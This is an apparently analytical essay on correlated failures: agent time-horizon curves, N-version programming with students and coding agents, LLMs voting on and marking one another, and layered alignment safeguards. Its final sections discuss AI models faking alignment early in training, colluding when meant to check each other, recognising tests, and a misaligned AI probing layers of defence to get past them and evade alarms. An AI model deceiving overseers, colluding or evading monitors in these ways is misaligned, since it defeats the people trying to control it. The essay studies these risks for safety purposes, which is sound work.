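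At high success rates, the choice between a constant rate and the Weibull curve matters more than other sources of error. Switching to the Weibull curve changes the 99% length by a factor of 17. In a March note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) suggested that 80% lengths should perhaps be about 20% longer. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual spread between people, would change the lengths by a factor of 2.3.

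### A falling rate that no task has

Hamilton took the low shape values to mean that agents do better as a task goes on, perhaps by overcoming problems early. But METR's curve compares tasks of different lengths and does not follow any one task from beginning to end. Ord had noted in a 2025 footnote that mixing easy and hard tasks could produce the same pattern.

Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a half-life of 16 hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of one hour. Each task has a constant failure rate.

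| Task length | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | All tasks | Constant rate fitted to the one-hour result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 96% | 50% | 73% | 73% |
| 4 hours | 84% | 6% | 45% | 28% |
| 16 hours | 50% | 0.002% | 25% | 0.6% |

As with repeated attempts to get past a model's safeguards, the average success rate falls far more slowly than any constant failure rate allows. For long tasks, this is because nearly all the successes come from the easy ones. Mixing easy and hard tasks also means that success in one hour is not independent of success in the next, since getting through the first hour raises the chance that the task is easy from 50% to 66%.

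Zhao proves that no logistic or Weibull curve of this kind, however precisely measured, can rule out a constant or even a rising failure rate within each task. In one simulation, every task had a constant failure rate but difficulty varied, and the fitted Weibull shape was 0.53, lower than the 0.6 that changed Ord's mind.

### Running the same task twice

Repeated runs contain information that the curve lacks. If every task had a 50% chance of success, two runs of the same task would both succeed a quarter of the time. If agents always solved half the tasks and never solved the rest, both runs would succeed half the time.

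METR's data are closer to the second pattern. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs consisted entirely of successes or entirely of failures. A model that assumes independent runs and uses METR's type of curve predicts about 60%.

Zhao used this agreement to test whether the failure rate is constant. If it is, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once at a two-hour task. This holds even if tasks differ in difficulty, as long as the mix of difficulty is the same at every length. If failure times follow a Weibull distribution with shape k, the equivalent single task lasts 2^(1/k) hours, which is 3.2 hours if k is 0.6 and 1.4 hours if k is 2. An equivalent length above two hours therefore points to a falling rate, and one below two hours to a rising rate.

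For the five most capable models in METR's older data, Zhao's estimates are between 1.2 and 1.35 hours, and every 95% interval is below two hours. These estimates use pairs of runs from different batches, because runs launched together might fail together for technical reasons. In the newer data, three of the five models that allow this comparison also have intervals below two hours. But none of ten models had an interval below two hours when Zhao used all pairs of runs and kept only tasks that people had been timed on.

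None of Zhao's main analyses significantly supports a falling failure rate. The evidence for a rising rate depends on assumptions that can't be checked with the data, including a constant mix of difficulty. A rising rate may also mean only that tasks get harder for agents faster than they get longer for people. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks that take people 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, while difficulty rises steadily with human time outside that range. Settling the question would require running the same task at several lengths.

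How the failure rate changes within a task determines whether it helps to divide a long task among fresh agents. If the rate really falls within a task with a shape of 0.6, one agent has a 20% chance of completing a task of length 4T, while four agents that each do a quarter of it have only a 6% chance of all succeeding, because each restarts at the high initial rate. Dividing the task makes no difference if each task has a constant rate, and it helps if the rate rises.

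### Dangerous tasks and critical ones

Suppose a dangerous task would take an expert four weeks and the best agent's 50% length is one week. The agent's chance of success is 6% with a constant failure rate and 20% with the Weibull curve. In ten independent attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once is 48% with the constant rate and 90% with the Weibull curve. A 50% length well short of the dangerous task is therefore weak reassurance, particularly if it doubles every 3.6 months and so reaches four weeks in about seven months.

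Ten attempts may help much less than that, because attempts at the same task are not independent. If the 20% consists of tasks that the agent always solves, ten attempts at any other task would not help. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, near the length at which GPT-5 succeeds half the time, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on a third, and had mixed results on the rest. It therefore solved about two-thirds of the tasks at least once. If each run had an independent 50% chance of success, it would have solved 98% of them at least once in six runs per task, METR's usual number.

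Critical tasks need an agent that almost never fails, and the curves differ most in the task length at which they predict such reliability. If the current pace continued and the curve kept its shape, going from 50% to 99% success on 40-hour tasks would take 22 months under a constant failure rate and 37 months under the Weibull curve. The 17-fold difference in the length at which agents succeed 99% of the time thus amounts to a delay of about 15 months.

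These figures all apply to tasks like METR's, which have clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR expects task lengths to range over several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) converted general capability scores into METR-style task lengths at 80% success. The results were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for work inside the company and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam's lengths are extrapolations, and the companies may measure tasks differently, but a gap that large could matter more than the choice of curve.

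Someone concerned with one critical task can test an agent on that task instead. By the reasoning behind the 3/n rule, six successes in six attempts are still consistent with a true success rate as low as 61%, and showing 99% reliability takes about 300 independent successes in a row.

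## Using several language models to check one another

If one AI agent isn't reliable enough for a critical task, a developer can give the task to several and compare their answers. Separately written programs can vote on each output, or a second model can review what the first wrote. Both arrangements work well if the errors are independent. For example, a majority of three voters that are each wrong 1% of the time would be wrong only 0.03% of the time.

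Engineers first tried this with human programmers. In N-version programming, separate teams write N programs from one specification, all the programs run on the same input, and the system uses the majority output. Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, reported a large test of whether such programs fail independently.

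Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs for a simple anti-missile system, which decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked alone, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a well-tested reference program. They counted a failure if any of a program's 241 outputs for an input was wrong.

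The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. But at least two of the 27 programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs failed independently, the expected number of such inputs would be close to a million times the sum of p_i × p_j over all 351 pairs of programs, where p_i is the failure rate of program i. That gives about 127, a tenth of the number observed.

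Many programmers had made the same mistakes. One task was to check whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Two programs with this fault failed 231 and 37 times, and the first failed on every input that the second failed on. Recruiting programmers from two universities gave little protection against shared faults, because all those that Knight and Leveson had found by then affected programs from both.

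About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that testing may be partly responsible, since it catches ordinary slips and leaves the subtle misconceptions that many people share. If so, more thorough testing makes each program more reliable, but the remaining errors are more alike across programs.

Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to this one small problem and did not claim that N-version programming never works. Some of its proponents still attacked the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accuses them of misrepresenting it.

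### Hard inputs are hard for everyone

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) explains algebraically why programs can fail together even if their programmers have nothing in common.

Let θ(x) be the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on input x, which measures how difficult the input is. Two programs chosen separately both fail on that input with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

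P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

because the variance of any quantity is its mean square minus its squared mean. The first term, (E[θ])², is the figure that an analyst gets by assuming independence. The second term is zero only if every input is equally difficult.

Suppose two programs each have a 0.1% chance of failing on 90% of inputs and a 10% chance on the other 10%. The average failure chance is 1.09%, and squaring it would put the chance that both fail at 0.012%. But averaging the squares gives 0.9 × 0.001² + 0.1 × 0.1², or 0.10%, which is about eight times as high. If the first program fails, the input is probably one of the hard ones, so the chance that the second fails rises from 1.09% to 9.2%.

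| Failure rate | If independent | With easy and hard inputs |
|---|---|---|
| One program | 1.09% | 1.09% |
| Majority of three | 0.035% | 0.28% |
| All three | 0.00013% | 0.010% |

Voting among three programs therefore cuts the failure rate by a factor of four in this example, rather than the factor of 31 expected if the programs failed independently. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's own examples, where a single program fails 0.02% of the time, getting the failure rate below one in a billion takes 17 programs instead of the five that would be enough under independence.

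Adding voters can make a wrong result more likely. If 60% of programmers would mishandle a certain input, a single program fails on it 60% of the time, a majority vote of three programs fails 65% of the time, and a majority vote of 15 fails 79% of the time. As the number of programs grows, the vote converges on the answer most of them give, even if that answer is wrong.

The variance term describes programs that all come from the same population of programmers. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* extends the theory to deliberately different development methods and shows that these can make joint failure less likely. If two methods have difficulties θA and θB, the formula becomes

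P(both fail) = E[θA] × E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

and the covariance can be negative. If the second method struggles with a different 10% of inputs from the first, joint failure in the example above falls to 0.002%, about a sixth of the independent figure. The benefit comes from having different weak spots, and two methods can look very different on paper without having them.

### Redundancy without independence

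A vote can be useful even if the errors aren't independent. Hatton (1997) concluded in *N-version design versus one good version* that several versions are more reliable than one "good" version, and cost-effective in the long run, especially when failure is expensive.

If a vote among three programs is wrong whenever at least two of them fail on the same input, Knight and Leveson's counts imply that the average group of three fails about 37 times in a million. It would fail about once if the programs failed independently. The average single program fails 702 times in a million, so voting still reduces failures by a factor of 19.

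The size of that reduction depends on what the buyer would have done without a vote. One bad program caused half of the failures in the experiment, and more than half of the programs failed fewer than 100 times. A vote protects well against choosing the bad program by accident, but it helps much less if the buyer can already tell which programs are good.

The other objection is that three programs cost roughly three times as much as one, and a team could spend the same money on improving a single program. According to leepike (2009), in *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time*, the computer scientist Lui Sha compared the two uses of a fixed budget in 2001 and almost always preferred the single program. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), who study diverse software, write in *N-version design Versus one Good Version* that experiments show it to be more reliable "on average", which does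 not guarantee that any particular set of programs will be more reliable.

Butler and Finelli point out in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify the assumption that very reliable programs fail independently. If two programs each fail once in 100,000 runs, independence implies that they fail together once in 10 billion. By the 3/n rule, confirming that rate would take 30 billion tests without a joint failure.

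Two programs can also raise an alarm when they disagree, instead of voting on an answer. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by too much. Swedish railways used two programs for signals around Gothenburg, where a disagreement turned the lights red. In the example with easy and hard inputs, this arrangement lets an error through on at most 0.10% of inputs, compared with 1.09% for one program, and raises an alarm, true or false, on about 2% of inputs. This is worthwhile if stopping is safe, which it often is for a train but seldom for an aircraft without a backup.

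### Coding agents repeat the experiment

A coding agent can write another version of a program for very little money, which changes the cost side of the argument. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave Knight and Leveson's specification to 69 combinations of agent system, language model and programming language. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests, and 27 of those never failed on a million inputs.

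| Per million inputs | Students, 27 programs | Coding agents, 48 programs |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs on which two or more fail | 1,255 | 429 |
| The same, if independent | 127 | 115 |
| Average failures of one program | 702 | 387 |
| Average failures of three voting | about 37 | 131 |
| The same, if independent | about 1 | about 0.3 |

The agents' programs are closer to independence than the students' were on the first two rows, but voting reduced the agents' failures only by a factor of three, compared with 19 for the students. This is because the first row counts an input once whether two programs fail on it or 20. Nine in ten of the students' joint failures involved between two and four programs. The agents' totals are consistent with a much larger group of 18 of the 48 programs failing on the same 419 inputs.

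That group included programs in all three languages and from several agent systems. The most common mistake was again geometric. The programs had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is larger than necessary when the points form a long, flat triangle.

The threefold improvement is weaker evidence for N-version programming with agents than it appears, because most of the improvement comes from outvoting one bad program. That program caused 56% of all the failures, and the other 47 failed only about 173 times each on average. A group of three had a 32% chance of failing at least once in the million tests, compared with 44% for a single program. Ron and colleagues consider their results the strongest evidence so far that the method is useful.

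Larger votes would have done better here. Since 30 of the 48 programs handled the 419 inputs correctly, a vote among all 48 would have been right on every one. A larger vote would not have helped if most of the agents had made the mistake or misread an ambiguous specification.

### Five votes on 224 problems

A single specification is a narrow basis for conclusions about AI. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve language models write programs for 224 competition problems in five programming languages, using three styles of prompt. They discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests and simulated votes among the rest.

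Their main measure is the share of the promised gain that a vote delivers:

(reliability of the vote − average reliability of its members) / (reliability if independent − average reliability of its members)

A program or vote counts as reliable on a problem only if it passes every test. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 88% to 91%. This was 44% of the gain expected under independence, which implies that five independent programs would have reached about 95%. With three programs the share was 43%, so adding two more hardly changed it.

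Mixing models helped far more than mixing languages or prompts.

| Five programs that share the same | Share of the promised gain | Share if they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 24% | 44% |
| Programming language | 37% | 44% |
| Style of prompt | 42% | 44% |

Five programs from one model make a poor panel, like the five simulated experts from one model in the cyberattack estimates. Choosing which models to combine helps more than simply mixing them. Votes that combined programs from GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the two models whose failures overlapped least, achieved 69% of the predicted gain. But no combination beat the best single model, GPT-OSS, which reached 98% alone. Votes that combined it with GPT-4.1-mini reached 97%.

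The figure calculated under independence assumes that all the tests for a problem are equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee's formula shows that ordinary differences in difficulty are enough to produce joint failures, so the missing 56% doesn't prove that the models share a hidden flaw. A user of the vote still loses that 56%, whatever the cause.

Test results can also make programs with a shared flaw look diverse. Nogueira and colleagues inspected about 650 faulty programs by hand. On one problem, 34 of them failed the tests in 16 different patterns, but most had the same underlying fault. They relied on overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, when the answer depended on how the values were arranged. The patterns differed because different tests exposed this fault in different programs.

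The twelve models in the study did not include the largest ones available, partly because of cost. The stronger models overlapped less with the others, which is mildly encouraging, but in question answering stronger models overlap more.

### Two models, one wrong answer

On a multiple-choice question, checking one model's answer against another's is dangerous when both choose the same wrong option, because their agreement looks like confirmation. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models gave the same answer on questions that both got wrong.

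On Helm, a public leaderboard with results for 71 models on 14,042 four-option questions, when two models both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time. Choosing at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, where most questions have ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

Suppose two models each get 80% of four-option questions right. If their errors are independent and random, an answer they agree on is right 98% of the time. Now suppose that when one model is wrong, the other is also wrong 60% of the time, and their wrong answers then match 60% of the time, as on Helm. An answer they agree on is then right 91% of the time. Checking for agreement still cuts the error rate from 20% to 9%, but a user who assumed independence would expect 2%.

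More accurate models agreed more often when wrong. On Helm, when both models in a pair were one standard deviation more accurate than average, their agreement rate was about 13 points higher than an average pair's. Coming from the same company added only two points. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, sharing a company added about seven points and sharing an underlying design added about eight, while the same difference in accuracy added five.

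The link with accuracy could have several causes. Strong models may learn the same things from similar data. Weak models also make many careless errors, which scatter over all the options, while the errors that strong models still make are on questions with a convincing wrong answer. This second explanation resembles Knight and Leveson's suggestion about testing. In the programming study, by contrast, weaker models often shared simple faults, such as using an algorithm too slow for large inputs, which the strongest models avoided.

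Mistakes in the answer key also make models appear to share errors, because two models that both give the true answer are both marked wrong. If 2% of the key's answers are wrong, they account for about 5% of the apparent errors of a model that scores 60%, but about 20% for a model that scores 90%.

Shared errors also distort tests in which one language model marks another's answers. Suppose the marker is right on 90% of questions and the other model on 70%, and the second model misses every question that the marker misses. If their wrong answers on those questions match 60% of the time, the marker accepts the 70% of answers that are right plus 6% that are wrong, and gives a score of 76%. With independent errors it would give 64%, because it would reject many correct answers and accept very few wrong ones. Kim and colleagues found that markers inflated the scores of models less accurate than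 themselves, especially models from the same company or family, and deflated the scores of more accurate ones.

### A baseline for agreement

The 60% agreement on wrong answers is surprising compared with random choice, but unconnected models could also reach it because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Suppose 80% of the wrong answers to a question go to one option and 10% to each of the other two. Two unconnected models that both answer wrongly would then match with probability 0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1², or 66%.

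The right baseline depends on what someone wants to know. The independent figure of one-third is the right one for deciding how far to trust a vote, because the vote fails when too many models choose the same wrong option, whatever the reason. Finding out whether two particular models share a flaw requires comparing them with other models on the same questions, since without that comparison every pair will seem to share one.

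Language models pick some option letters more often than others, which can make their answers match by chance. In the tests for *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), GPT-4.1 picked D only about 15% of the time. Ding corrected for this bias by comparing the observed matches with a baseline that preserved each model's tendency to pick certain letters.

| Compared with GPT-4.1 | Questions both got wrong | Same wrong answer | Expected from letter habits |
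|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 67% | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 71% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 50% | 27% |

The first two differences are statistically significant, and the third is not. With so few questions, their sizes are very uncertain. The baseline also doesn't account for options that are tempting because of their content, so the table can't show whether the models from the two companies have a special connection.

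Ding also repeatedly asked GPT-4.1 each science question in the study. On 77% of the questions, at least 80% of its answers were the same, and in 48% of those cases the majority answer was wrong. Repeating a question measures how consistent a model's answers are, which is a weak guide to whether they are correct.

A more complete baseline appears in Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. They ran 38 models on ten benchmarks and looked at the cases in which at least one model of a pair was wrong. If the two models have error rates p and q, the expected share of these cases in which both give the same wrong answer is

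pq / (p + q − pq) × h

The fraction is the chance that both models are wrong, given that at least one is. The factor h is the chance that two wrong answers to the same question match, which Tieman and Markou estimated from the other 36 models. If each model has an error rate of 30% and h is 0.5, the expected share is about 9%. They then expressed the observed excess as a fraction of the largest possible excess. If the two models gave the same wrong answer in 20% of the cases, the result would be (20 − 9)/(100 − 9), or 12%.

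This corrects for tempting options but not for questions that are hard for everyone, because the fraction is still calculated as if the two models' errors were independent. If both models miss the same 30% of questions because those are the hard ones, the measure is about 45% even if their errors have no other connection.

To predict which pairs of models would fail together, Tieman and Markou had the models answer unrelated open-ended prompts and measured how much one model's text helped to compress the other's. This method detects shared patterns without looking at meaning. Excess agreement averaged 8.6% among the pairs that shared the fewest patterns and 16.7% among those that shared the most. Similarity of meaning made no visible difference on its own, with averages of 13.9% and 14.1% at the two extremes.

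Choosing models that write differently might therefore halve the excess. But difference in writing is only weakly related to shared failure. After Tieman and Markou adjusted for accuracy and similarity of meaning, the rank correlation between the two was −0.22, so the measure is better for comparing large groups of pairs than for choosing a single pair.

### Fifteen models and Colombian law

Few studies compare a majority vote of many models with the best single model on the same exam. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option questions. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5%. A majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

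The average model scored 74.6%, and majority voting did almost ten points better than picking a model at random. Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting does not help, but this is true only for someone who already knows which model is best. A majority vote of fifteen independent models with the same average would score about 98%, so the actual gain was about 40% of what independence would have given, close to the 44% in the programming study.

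These results clearly show that some questions were harder than others. If the models' errors had been independent, all 15 would have been right on the same question only about three times, but this happened 95 times. There would also have been practically no chance of all 15 missing the same question, but they all missed the same five.

Command R, which scored 57.7%, also counted as much as Gemini in the vote. Dropping the weakest models or giving their votes less weight would probably have narrowed the gap to the best model, but it is hard to predict by how much because the four strongest models also tended to give the same answers.

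The 98.4% figure does not establish Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that the models collectively know the answer and that voting fails to extract it. If 15 people guessed at random among four options, at least one of them would be right 98.7% of the time. The models clearly know much more than random guessers, but this figure can't show that.

They also report that the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This number should also be compared with a baseline. If it is the share that chose the most popular wrong option, a question that only one model missed counts as 100%, and two models choosing at random among three wrong options would average 67%.

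Some of the shared errors had little to do with how the models reason. Among the ten hardest questions, two depended on a government resolution that the models had not received, one depended on a court ruling more recent than their training data, and one had a mistake in its answer options. Supplying the missing documents would help with the first three questions, probably for all the models at once, but adding a sixteenth model would not help with any of the four.

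## Layered alignment techniques that may fail together

Few developers expect any single safeguard to be perfect, so they combine different ones. A company may train a model to refuse harmful requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and monitor how people use it after release. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), an update to an international scientific review, reports that developers are adopting this strategy, called defence in depth, and that combining safeguards from different stages strengthens protection against misuse. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* describes a diagram in the review's 2026 edition that illustrates the strategy with the Swiss cheese model. Each layer of defence is a slice with holes, and an accident happens only when the holes line up.

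In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, first released as a preprint in October 2025, Dung and Mai (2026) asked how often alignment techniques fail together.

### Ten layers and one shared condition

Dung and Mai compare a single technique that fails 1% of the time with ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time, where harm occurs only if all ten fail. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion times. If the failures are perfectly correlated, so that each technique fails exactly when the others do, all ten fail together 10% of the time, ten times as often as the single technique.

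The truth is probably somewhere in between. The next table adds a common cause that makes every layer fail, while keeping each layer's overall failure rate at 10%.

| Layers | All fail, if independent | All fail, 0.1% chance of the shared condition | All fail, 1% chance of the shared condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.1% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.20% | 1.07% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.10% | 1.00% |
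| 10 | 0.00000001% | 0.10% | 1.00% |

With a 1% chance of the shared condition, the second and third layers help a lot and the other seven do almost nothing. To defend a figure of one in ten billion, a developer would have to show that no shared condition is more likely than that. Dung and Mai don't claim that anyone can show this. They use the figure to illustrate how low the risk would be if the layers failed independently.

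Shared failures also affect which layer to add next. Suppose a stack fails 1% of the time, always because of the shared condition. Adding a technique that fails 1% of the time, always under that same condition, leaves the risk at 1%. Adding one that fails half the time, but for unrelated reasons, cuts the risk to 0.5%. Dung and Mai therefore argue that researchers should often prefer a less reliable technique with different weaknesses to a more reliable one that shares the existing techniques' weaknesses.

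Layered alignment borrows the idea of defence in depth from fields such as nuclear power, where a plant needs reliable equipment, and surveillance and emergency plans in case that equipment fails. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws lessons from the Large Hadron Collider, notes that two protection channels are less likely to fail together if, for example, they measure different physical quantities or use different power sources. Nuclear engineers can also check their assumptions against decades of recorded joint failures, but AI developers have no such record.

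### Seven techniques and seven conditions

Dung and Mai chose seven techniques to represent the main approaches to alignment. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answers they rate highly. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces or supplements the human raters with an AI that follows written principles. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model, in the hope that the model will outperform its supervisor.

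In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, on the theory that arguing for the truth is easier than arguing for a falsehood. Representation engineering looks for patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, then strengthens or suppresses them. In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task into easier ones for weaker AIs, trains a stronger AI on the combined result, and repeats the process. Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain observations and answer questions without pursuing goals.

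They then asked whether each technique has a non-negligible chance of failing under each of seven conditions:

- Developers are unwilling or unable to pay what the technique costs, usually in lower performance. Dung and Mai call this cost a safety tax.
- AI becomes extremely capable, or its abilities jump suddenly.
- Models learn early in training to pretend that they share their developers' goals.
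- AI systems collude when they are supposed to check one another.
- Training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave in many other areas. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.
- Judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
- A model behaves well in training but generalises dangerously to new situations.

| Condition | RLHF | RLAIF | Weak-to-strong | Debate | Representation engineering | Scientist AI | Iterated amplification |
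|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety tax | safe | safe | safe | unclear | safe | at risk | at risk |
| Extreme or sudden capability | at risk | at risk | at risk | at risk | safe | unclear | safe |
| Early deception | at risk | at risk | at risk | safe | at risk | safe | safe |
| Collusion | safe | at risk | at risk | at risk | safe | unclear | safe |
| Emergent misalignment | at risk | at risk | at risk | at risk | safe | safe | safe |
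| Judging as hard as doing | at risk | at risk | at risk | at risk | safe | safe | safe |
| Dangerous generalisation | at risk | at risk | at risk | at risk | at risk | safe | at risk |

RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation are cheap and easy to combine, but they work poorly as layered defences. RLHF is at risk under five conditions, and the other two are at risk under the same five plus collusion. According to the table, a developer who adds them to RLHF gains no extra protection against those five conditions.

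All three also work by adjusting the same network. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) compares a model protected only by such methods to a doughnut mistaken for a stack of Swiss cheese. More training may shrink the hole, but it doesn't add another layer. The paper also advises against using a model to guard itself. One reason, given in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), is that a model tends to overlook the same flaws it tends to write.

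If representation engineering is added to the three cheap techniques, only early deception and dangerous generalisation threaten all four. If debate is added as well, only dangerous generalisation threatens all five. Dung and Mai therefore see combining debate with representation engineering as a large opportunity, but they knew of no leading general-purpose model trained with debate, and they consider it an open question whether debate works in practice.

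Dangerous generalisation threatens six of the seven techniques. The exception is Scientist AI, which aims to remove the AI's goals instead of training it to have good ones. But Dung and Mai expect such a system to be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, so companies would have a strong incentive not to build it. They suggest that publicly funded projects might be better placed to accept the lower capability.

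The paper's table and text disagree in a few places. The table lists iterated amplification as safe from early deception and collusion, but the text describes it as possibly prone to both. That would give it four weaknesses instead of two, which undermines the claim that it is one of the two techniques with the fewest. Even in the table, it only ties with representation engineering. For Scientist AI, extreme capability is a weakness in the text but "unclear" in the table.

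Dung and Mai also make a slip about the recommended pair, representation engineering and debate. They write that representation engineering is prone to early deception but not to the conditions that threaten debate. However, their table and their analysis of the technique both include dangerous generalisation, which threatens debate too. The two techniques are therefore complementary on most conditions, but not on dangerous generalisation, which Dung and Mai consider among the most pressing. None of these discrepancies changes the result for the three cheap techniques.

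### From a shared weakness to a joint failure

The entries are judgements, and some rest on weak evidence. Dung and Mai call their analysis "highly exploratory and uncertain". They mark RLAIF as vulnerable to emergent misalignment by analogy with RLHF, because nobody outside the companies knows whether the models in the original experiments had RLAIF training. They mark debate as safe from deception because of mathematical results that hold under idealised assumptions.

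Even if every entry is right, the table doesn't show how strongly the failures are correlated. Suppose dangerous generalisation has a 10% chance of occurring, and the six vulnerable techniques fail only when it occurs. If it gives each technique an independent 30% chance of failing, all six fail together about once in 14,000 times. If it makes every technique fail, all six fail together one time in ten, but the table would be the same.

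In both cases, though, the probability of joint failure is 100,000 times the product of the six separate failure rates. A shared condition can therefore make an estimate that assumes independence useless even when the stack is still fairly safe.

The table could also make techniques look more independent than they are, because the conditions may occur together. Debate may fail if AI systems collude, and representation engineering may fail if a model is deceptive from early on. Suppose each condition has a 10% chance, and each technique fails exactly when its condition occurs. If the conditions are independent, both techniques fail 1% of the time. But a model that deceives its developers may be more likely to collude with another model. If half of deceptive models collude, both techniques fail 5% of the time.

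The seven conditions can't cover everything either. For example, models that recognise tests could lead a developer to overestimate how well all of the layers work at once. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes such models as increasingly common.

Other omissions make the analysis too pessimistic. Dung and Mai looked only at training and design. They left out monitoring, testing and governance, which they describe as promising parts of a stack precisely because these methods work so differently. The overlap among RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation is a good reason to distrust a company that relies on training alone, but a much weaker reason to distrust one that also filters outputs and monitors use.

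### An adversary who looks for the holes

Unlike a reactor, a human attacker or a misaligned AI might search for weak points in the safety systems. OscarD (2025) argues in *When is defense in depth unhelpful?* that an intelligent adversary can probe every layer and target the weakest point of each. A sufficiently capable adversary may get past any number of weak layers with little extra effort, so building a single very secure layer could be better.

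This objection fits the common-cause model if the adversary's skill is the shared condition. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the adversary is skilled enough to get through every ordinary layer. Twenty ordinary layers then leave a risk of at least 2%, while adding one exceptional layer that stops half of such adversaries cuts that 2% to 1%. The objection therefore supports Dung and Mai's warning about independence.

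It is a more serious problem for their table. If debate and representation engineering have different weaknesses, an accident is unlikely to trigger both, but an adversary may be able to do so deliberately. A low correlation observed in ordinary failures would then be a poor guide to attacks. Dung and Mai partly allow for this, since deception and collusion are things a hostile AI would do, and their definition of emergent misalignment includes cases that someone causes on purpose.

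*The solution to alignment is many not one* (2023) concedes that a powerful misaligned AI might break every layer of defence at once, but argues that the AI wouldn't know exactly which defences it faced. This argument is reasonable if the details of the defences are secret, but weaker if the developer publishes its methods or the AI helped build them.

As OscarD notes, a weak layer that doesn't stop an attack may still delay the adversary or reveal the attack. If each of ten layers has a 30% chance of raising the alarm and the alarms are independent, there is a 97% chance that at least one goes off. If any trick that evades one alarm evades them all, the chance is only 30%, so the detection benefit of extra layers also depends on independence.

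OscarD's other main objection is that each extra layer makes the system harder to understand and creates new interactions. Suppose every pair of layers has a 0.1% chance of interfering in a way that disables the entire defence. Three layers form three pairs, which adds a 0.3% risk of failure, and ten layers form 45 pairs, which adds 4.4%. If there is also a 1% chance of a shared condition, three layers fail about 1.4% of the time and ten about 5.4%. The 0.1% is invented, but any such risk grows roughly with the square of the number of layers, while the benefit of each new layer shrinks.

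A reader called zeshen commented on the essay that safety engineers don't treat many weak barriers as a substitute for a strong one. They add barriers because even an excellent one sometimes fails. OscarD answered that budgets are limited, so developers have to choose between a few strong layers and many weaker ones. In Dung and Mai's example, the ten weak techniques are better than the single strong one only if the shared condition is less than about 1% likely.

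*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) criticises the Swiss cheese model as an older idea that assumes failures are random, and points to organisational practices that make disasters more likely. For instance, a company rushing to release an AI model might cut corners on training, testing and monitoring at once. The Swiss cheese model can be used without assuming that failures are random, but multiplying the failure rates of its layers is valid only if the layers fail independently.

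### The case for imperfect layers

A layer can be useful even if it isn't independent of the others. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) gives the example of a researcher who spots 80% of the hazards in an experiment and an AI assistant that spots 70%. If their errors are independent, 6% of the hazards escape both. If the assistant misses half of the hazards that the researcher misses, 10% escape both, which is half of what the researcher would miss alone. The assistant adds nothing only if it misses every hazard that the researcher misses.

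Combining training safeguards can help too. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) removed dangerous material from a model's training data and then added circuit breaking, a form of representation engineering that disrupts the model's internal patterns in undesirable situations. The combination resisted some kinds of attack better than filtering alone. Circuit breaking therefore covered some of the gaps that filtering left, but this doesn't show that the two fail independently.

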